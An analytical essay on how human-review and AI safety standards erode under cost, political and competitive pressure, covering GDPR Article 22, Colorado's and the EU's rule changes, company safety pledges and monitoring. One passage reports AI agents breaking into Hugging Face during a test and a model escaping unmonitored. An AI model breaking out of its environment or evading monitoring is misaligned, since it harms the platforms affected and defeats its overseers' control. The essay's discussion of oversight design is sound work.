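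Someone still has to discover the new mistakes. Two reviewers can estimate how many they are missing by checking the same drafts separately. Suppose one finds 40 real errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the first reviewer's errors, so her 30 are probably about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 60. Together they found 50, so about ten remain. The estimate assumes that all errors are equally easy to find and that the reviewers' misses are unrelated. If both overlook the same kind of omission, the true number is higher.

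The method cannot account for errors that nobody would recognise even with plenty of time and independent evidence, because nobody can plant them and no past catch rate applies to them. It also works better for reviewing finished drafts than for overseeing agents that act as they go. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they are running.

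### Reviewers who hold back or recognise the test

A standard that rises with good results gives reviewers a reason to hold back, which is known as the ratchet effect. But holding back is harder for a reviewer than for a factory worker. If she can't tell planted errors from real ones, she can lower her score only by signing rulings she believes are wrong, and most reviewers would presumably refuse to do that to a claimant. Once she can recognise the tests, though, she can safely miss a few, or catch them all and skim everything else.

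The best protection is to make the tests hard to recognise. The airport ratings suggest that a test has to fit its surroundings, so the outsider should write a whole draft around each error rather than alter a sentence in an existing one. Tests should also not be repeated too soon. When European airports use complete images of bags with weapons in them, the system has to make it unlikely that a screener sees the same image twice within 12 months.

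An office can check whether this has worked by running a covert test of its own. An outsider could submit invented claims with realistic documents, let the tool draft the rulings, and identify the errors in the drafts before reviewers see them. If reviewers catch 85 per cent of the planted errors but only 65 per cent of comparable errors in the invented claims, they have probably learned to spot the tests. The office should then disregard the record until it has new tests.

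This reduces the problem but does not remove it. Four years of airport data were not enough to separate skill from familiarity, and an office with 200 errors a quarter would have far less data. The office should therefore raise the standard only after reviewers have matched the higher result on material they have never seen. Slow collusion would be harder to detect. If all the reviewers quietly agreed to spend less effort on difficult cases, their results would look just like those of a team doing its best.

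### Records set with weaker tools

During testing, Nevada's appeals tool sometimes cited the wrong state law, an error an experienced referee could probably spot quickly. If an office set its record catch rate with a tool like that, equally skilled reviewers might not match it with a better tool. Claimants might still be better off. Suppose the old tool got 100 rulings in 1,000 wrong and reviewers caught 85 of them, so 15 wrong rulings went out. If the new tool gets 20 in 1,000 wrong and reviewers catch 12, the catch rate falls from 85 to 60 per cent, but only 8 wrong rulings go out.

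The fairest way to adjust the record is to test the same reviewers on errors from both versions in the same quarter. If they catch 82 per cent of the old version's errors and 70 per cent of the new one's, the new errors are harder to catch by about 12 percentage points, and the standard for the new version can start at 68 per cent instead of 80. The office should do this before it retires the old version, because the comparison will be difficult afterwards.

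Repeated adjustments could bring back the drift. Five new versions, each 5 points harder to check than the last, would lower the standard from 80 to 55, even with an accurate measurement justifying each step. A fixed minimum therefore has to stay in force alongside the record. If reviewers cannot meet it with the new version, the office has to give them more time or better evidence, or keep using the old version.

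That could mean rejecting a tool that would issue fewer wrong rulings. Legislators could instead accept the tool and lower the minimum, but claimants would then depend more on the software's accuracy and less on anyone's ability to correct it. Records of past performance cannot show whether that exchange is worthwhile.

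## Whether the standards survive commercial and political pressure

An office that falls below its minimum has to hire reviewers, slow its queue or go back to an older tool, all of which cost money immediately. The agency, its software supplier and the minister responsible for the queue feel the effects at once, while the claimants who benefit do not yet know that they would otherwise get a wrong ruling. Suppose a strict minimum costs an agency £1 million a year and saves 20,000 claimants an average of £100 each, or £2 million in total. No claimant would hire a lobbyist to protect £100, but the agency's director can ask the legislature to relax the minimum. Businesses also resist because they may lose customers to a rival that skips the standard and charges less.

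### Why promises made in advance are hard to keep

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a policy can be the best one to announce but the wrong one to carry out, even if nobody's aims have changed. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams to protect them. But once the houses exist, the dams are worth building. People can foresee this, so they build the houses. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

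A limit on AI-drafted rulings has the same weakness. Suppose hiring enough reviewers would cost an office £1 million, and breaching the limit would cost it £3 million if officials enforced it. If the office thinks the chance of a waiver is above two thirds, it expects to save money by not hiring. The queue then grows, and by the time the limit applies, a waiver is the kindest thing officials can do for the people waiting. This differs from Meadows' drift because the officials may remember the original standard perfectly and still think it was right.

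Kydland and Prescott preferred fixed rules to case-by-case judgement, but a legislature has trouble binding itself to a rule. On the usual American view, a later legislature can repeal any ordinary law by an ordinary majority. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002) that this view has no sound basis, since legislatures already bind their successors in other ways, such as by borrowing. Theirs is a minority position. Entrenchment would also preserve mistakes. If a tool became so accurate that referees spoiled more drafts than they corrected, a review rule that nobody could repeal would keep harming claimants.

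Political support may matter more to the standards' survival than legal barriers to changing them. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed American reforms after Congress had passed them. The tax reform of 1986 abolished many special tax breaks, but the lobbies and committees that had produced them survived, and new breaks soon appeared. Airline deregulation lasted. Congress closed the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines reorganised their networks around the new freedom, so few could easily go back. Patashnik concluded that a reform endures when it breaks up the arrangements behind the old policy and gives people reasons to invest in the new one. A duty to keep human reviewers does badly on this test, because it is only a cost to most employers, and the firms that might make a living from training and testing reviewers barely exist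 yet.

### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 of the GDPR stricter without any change to its text. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

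In the ruling, the judges considered how much the outcome depended on the machine, not how carefully the person who signed had worked. By the same reasoning, if referees almost always sign a tool's draft rulings, the tool may be making the decisions. The threshold for "strongly" is about as unclear as the threshold for "primarily" in California's SB 947.

Britain kept a copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it in February 2026, and the government said the change would remove uncertainty and help organisations automate responsibly. Organisations may now leave significant decisions to software on almost any legal ground, provided they tell the people affected and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. The stricter rule now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations used to need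 an exception before automating a decision, but now the person affected has to object afterwards. If few people object, most wrong decisions will stand. The act also lets a minister define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, even though the government itself uses many automated decision systems.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, but a lender has trouble showing necessity if an employee could decide on the loan instead. The proposal would have stopped that possibility from counting against the lender. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the change moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

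National governments then backed away from weakening Article 22. They began work in February on the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise had dropped the weaker version of the article. According to a recital in a Council working document, the data protection changes are meant to clarify and simplify "whilst preserving the same level of data protection". The Council was still negotiating them in April, when its presidency circulated a second compromise. Parliament must also agree to any final text.

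Britain and the EU started from nearly the same article, and Britain, where changing the law requires fewer people's consent, weakened it. A British government with a majority can usually pass its bills, while an EU law needs the support of most member governments as well as the European Parliament. The GDPR also has the kind of support Patashnik describes, from national data protection authorities, specialist lawyers and campaign groups. EDRi credits several of these for the Council's retreat, though it has an interest in saying so.

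### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on AI systems that make or influence important decisions, such as who gets jobs, loans and public benefits. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators spent two years and three sessions trying to amend the law. They replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

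| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programmes and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Human review after an adverse decision | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
| Definition of human review | None | Detailed |
| Start date | February 2026, then June 2026 | January 2027 |

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) and National Law Review's *Rocky Mountain Rewrite* (2026) describe the duties that Colorado legislators removed. Companies that use an AI tool must still tell people so, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision, let people correct wrong data, and keep records for three years.

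In one respect, the new act is the stricter of the two. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a reviewer to have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, understand the tool's limits and the main factors behind its output, and not default to the system's recommendation. Few laws come closer to prohibiting reviewers from approving decisions they haven't examined. The act also covers any tool that has more than a trivial influence on the outcome, which is broader than California's test of whether the technology replaced a human decision.

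The right to a review applies only when the review is technically feasible and commercially reasonable. Most decisions plainly meet the first condition, because someone is able to review them. The second depends on cost. Suppose 200 people a month ask a lender to reconsider a refusal, and each review takes half an hour. That is 100 hours of work, less than one full-time job. If a faulty update refused thousands of good applicants and 5,000 of them asked for a review, the lender would need 2,500 hours, or about 21 reviewers for a month if each has 120 hours for casework. The lender could then argue that the reviews were no longer commercially reasonable, so the right is weakest when the most people need it.

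The act also excludes tools used solely to summarise or draft material for human review in administrative work. A tool like Nevada's, which recommends a decision, would probably still be covered. But a supplier might avoid the act by removing the recommendation and leaving a draft that points to only one conclusion.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules. Before enforcing them against a company, he must give it 60 days to correct the violation if he thinks correction is possible, but he can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The act gives his department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work will take two fifths of one employee's time.

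Colorado may not enforce its new AI law at first. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the original law in federal court, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. The case could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that the state then accepted a court order that bars the attorney general from acting on violations of either law that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a planned request for an injunction. Colorado must finish its detailed regulations before that request is due. A company that refuses an applicant a review in January 2027 may therefore never face a penalty, and the applicant cannot sue under the act.

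### The EU's postponement

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, were to take effect in August 2026, or August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. A regulation passed in 2026 delayed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that legislators separated this change from the rest of the omnibus because the first deadline was close. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiations failed in April but produced an agreement in May, and that the official aim was to simplify the act while maintaining its level of protection. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU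 reached provisional agreement* (2026), less than seven weeks before the duties would have begun.

This is the mildest of the changes because it leaves the wording of Article 14 intact. The same regulation added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate images made without consent. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates, which are harder to postpone unnoticed.

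The delay is still a good example of the flood plain problem. Suppose one employer trained its reviewers in time for the August 2026 deadline and a competitor did nothing. The first employer spent money early that its competitor saved. Before December 2027, both will have a reason to wait and see whether legislators extend the deadline again.

### Company pledges and their rivals

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer would leave less careful ones to set the pace.

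Anthropic has since chosen to postpone the first stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek technology report, adds that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any safety incident had caused the delay. A company can evidently be cautious without a pledge. But outsiders can't tell from this delay what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it, which the pledge was supposed to settle.

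The pressure is also growing. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that the company had repeatedly warned investors it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Anthropic released two new frontier models the same month.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

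The clause still appears to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the document (Constantin, 2026). But in September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which discusses a model with critical hacking abilities, still referred readers to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 announcement that sets out the clause.

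Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its safety advisers judge whether safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", and the four conditions do not apply to that judgement. When the rival clause first appeared, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the whole document "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

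Both companies' standards float, but not in the way Meadows described. Her jogger compared herself with her own recent past and forgot what she used to manage. A company that lowers its safeguards to match a rival's still knows its old standard and can state how far it has fallen below it. Suppose five laboratories have safeguards that score 80 points and a sixth has safeguards that score 40. Under a clause like OpenAI's, all five could go down to 41, and if the sixth then fell to 20, they could follow it to 21. This is Meadows' escalation in reverse, and the opposite of a best-performance standard, because it ties everyone to the least careful competitor.

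An office that lowers its standards to match its own past performance needs a reliable record and a fixed minimum. These are of little use to a company that lowers its standards to match its rivals, because it already knows what it has given up. It needs some assurance that its rivals face the same rule. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent more computing power. If two laboratories have equal computing power, the one that monitors gets about a sixth less work done.

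Governments compete too. Colorado has to consider that employers can choose other states, and the EU has to consider that companies can develop their products in America. Donald Trump has argued for light federal rules, saying China might otherwise catch up.

### The case that the old rules were unworkable

The defenders of these changes have a good case for some of them. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both of Colorado's acts, called the original "pretty aggressive" and told reporters he may have been ahead of his time, according to CBS News (2026). The House vote was 57 to 6, according to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026), so the change had support from both parties. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) describes the result as narrower and more practical. A company can fill in an impact assessment without helping anyone, but an explanation and a properly defined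 review help the person who lost the job or the loan.

European regulators would have achieved little by enforcing duties that nobody had yet explained. Supporters of the British act can point out that human review sometimes worsens the results of an accurate tool. And if a rival would have built the same dangerous model soon afterwards, Anthropic's pause would have delayed it by a few months at most.

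One way to judge these arguments is to compare each change with the reason for it. The EU changed only the dates because standards were missing, so the remedy fits. Colorado's reason was the burden of programmes and assessments, which explains why legislators removed them, but not why human review, which the new act defines carefully, should depend on what a company finds reasonable to pay. A monthly cap on reviews, with a queue for the rest, would have limited the cost without letting companies refuse.

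Anthropic's reason justifies a conditional pledge, and the company could have promised to pause whenever its main rivals verifiably did the same. Its new condition instead depends on having a significant lead, which the company presumably assesses for itself. Anthropic also gains commercially from the change, which is a reason to want someone else's assessment, though it doesn't make the company's argument wrong.

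### Where standards became stricter

California, however, has strengthened some requirements. SB 947 created a new duty for employers, and the state's rules on automated decisions will apply to existing uses from January 2027. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can still lower its standards, but if it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

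OpenAI has tightened its practice considerably since July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI now requires monitoring of training runs on its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also trains frontier models without live internet access, requires a safety review before each new stage, and has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. This response fits Meadows's view that people respond to a sudden collapse but overlook a gradual one. If reviewers in an appeals office read a little less each year, no such incident will alert anyone to the decline.

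In September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). By the end of November outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic. Amodei wants them to have "employee-like access", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

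An evaluator who can read internal records and talk to staff should notice a lowered standard much sooner than an outsider could. But the company still decides whether to train or release a model, and as long as the arrangement is voluntary, it can also end the evaluator's access. METR's October assessment showed how much a company can remove from a published report. An embedded evaluator would be in a stronger position if she could report directly to a regulator and the company had to give a public reason for dismissing her.

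The stricter standards generally concern catastrophic risks and the containment of powerful systems. Apart from SB 947 and the SCHUFA ruling, standards that protect a person's right to have a human decide their case have mostly been weakened or delayed.

### What might hold a standard in place

The SCHUFA ruling exists because one refused borrower could go to court. The GDPR also lets non-profit groups act for the people affected, which matters because a single wrong decision is seldom worth a lawsuit. Colorado gives applicants no right to sue under its act, and California's legislators removed such a right from SB 947. Businesses fear that lawyers would bring thousands of claims over trivial paperwork faults. A legislature could meet most of that objection by allowing people to sue only for an order to carry out the review, not for damages. Letting campaign groups sue would also give them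 a reason to invest in the standard, in line with Patashnik's theory.

Someone independent must also be able to measure compliance. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November 2026, proposes limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they pass each threshold. It favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so nobody outside can verify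 them. The figures also measure the model's abilities, so an office would still need something like a seeded-error test to measure those of its staff.

Measurement matters most when rivals want to keep an agreement but do not trust each other. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, and that its September pause had "a real competitive cost". Suppose two laboratories each earn 3 units a quarter if both keep a standard, and 2 if both drop it, because an accident would hurt them both. If one secretly drops the standard while the other keeps it, the cheat earns 4 and the other earns 1. Compared with keeping the standard, the cheat gains 1 unit a quarter until the other finds out and drops the standard for good, and loses 1 unit a quarter after that.

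If the laboratories value next quarter's earnings at 90 per cent of this quarter's, cheating is profitable only if it stays hidden for at least seven quarters. If a close race lowers that value to 70 per cent, two quarters are enough. An annual audit would therefore protect the agreement in a calm market, but a race would require evaluators to be present all the time. The agreement becomes more fragile with more than two laboratories, since any one of them can break it. Amodei, who welcomed the voluntary White House accord on superintelligence, makes this point about it, arguing that even one company going back on its promises can endanger the public. An agreement to delay products could also look like a cartel, unless a government approves it.

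Legislation would bind all the companies at once, at least within one country. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a federal law that would include compulsory risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. Officials could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. The law would set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try only a 14-day wait on its own. The difference gives a rough idea of how much caution the company thinks is practical while its rivals have no such rule.

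The politics are uncertain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, even if the White House is unenthusiastic. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Some critics think they are too weak, and one congressman wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A national law would also not bind foreign rivals, so OpenAI wants international standards too, partly to solve what Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* calls collective action problems.

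Standards sometimes need to change, because tools improve and some rules are mistakes. Scheduled reviews allow for this, but it matters what happens if the reviewers do nothing. If a standard expires unless legislators renew it, opponents can end it just by causing delay. American appliance standards stay in force until legislators vote to lower them, so opponents have to win a public argument. Colorado's act tightens slightly by default, because the 60 days that companies get to correct a violation will disappear in 2030 unless legislators extend them. Unfortunately, the attorney general's duty to report annually on enforcement ends at the same time.

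Legislators could also delay any reduction in the minimum. If a reduction took effect two years after the vote, it would come too late to help an office with this year's queue, so the office would have less reason to let the queue grow and then ask for a lower minimum. Officials would still propose reductions for lasting reasons, such as a much better tool. The same majority could repeal the delay along with the standard, but it would have to do both openly.

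A real emergency, such as a recession that triples the number of claims, would need a quicker response. Officials could be allowed to suspend the minimum for three months at a time. Each suspension would end automatically, and officials would have to publish how many rulings went out without a proper review and later offer each of those claimants a full one.
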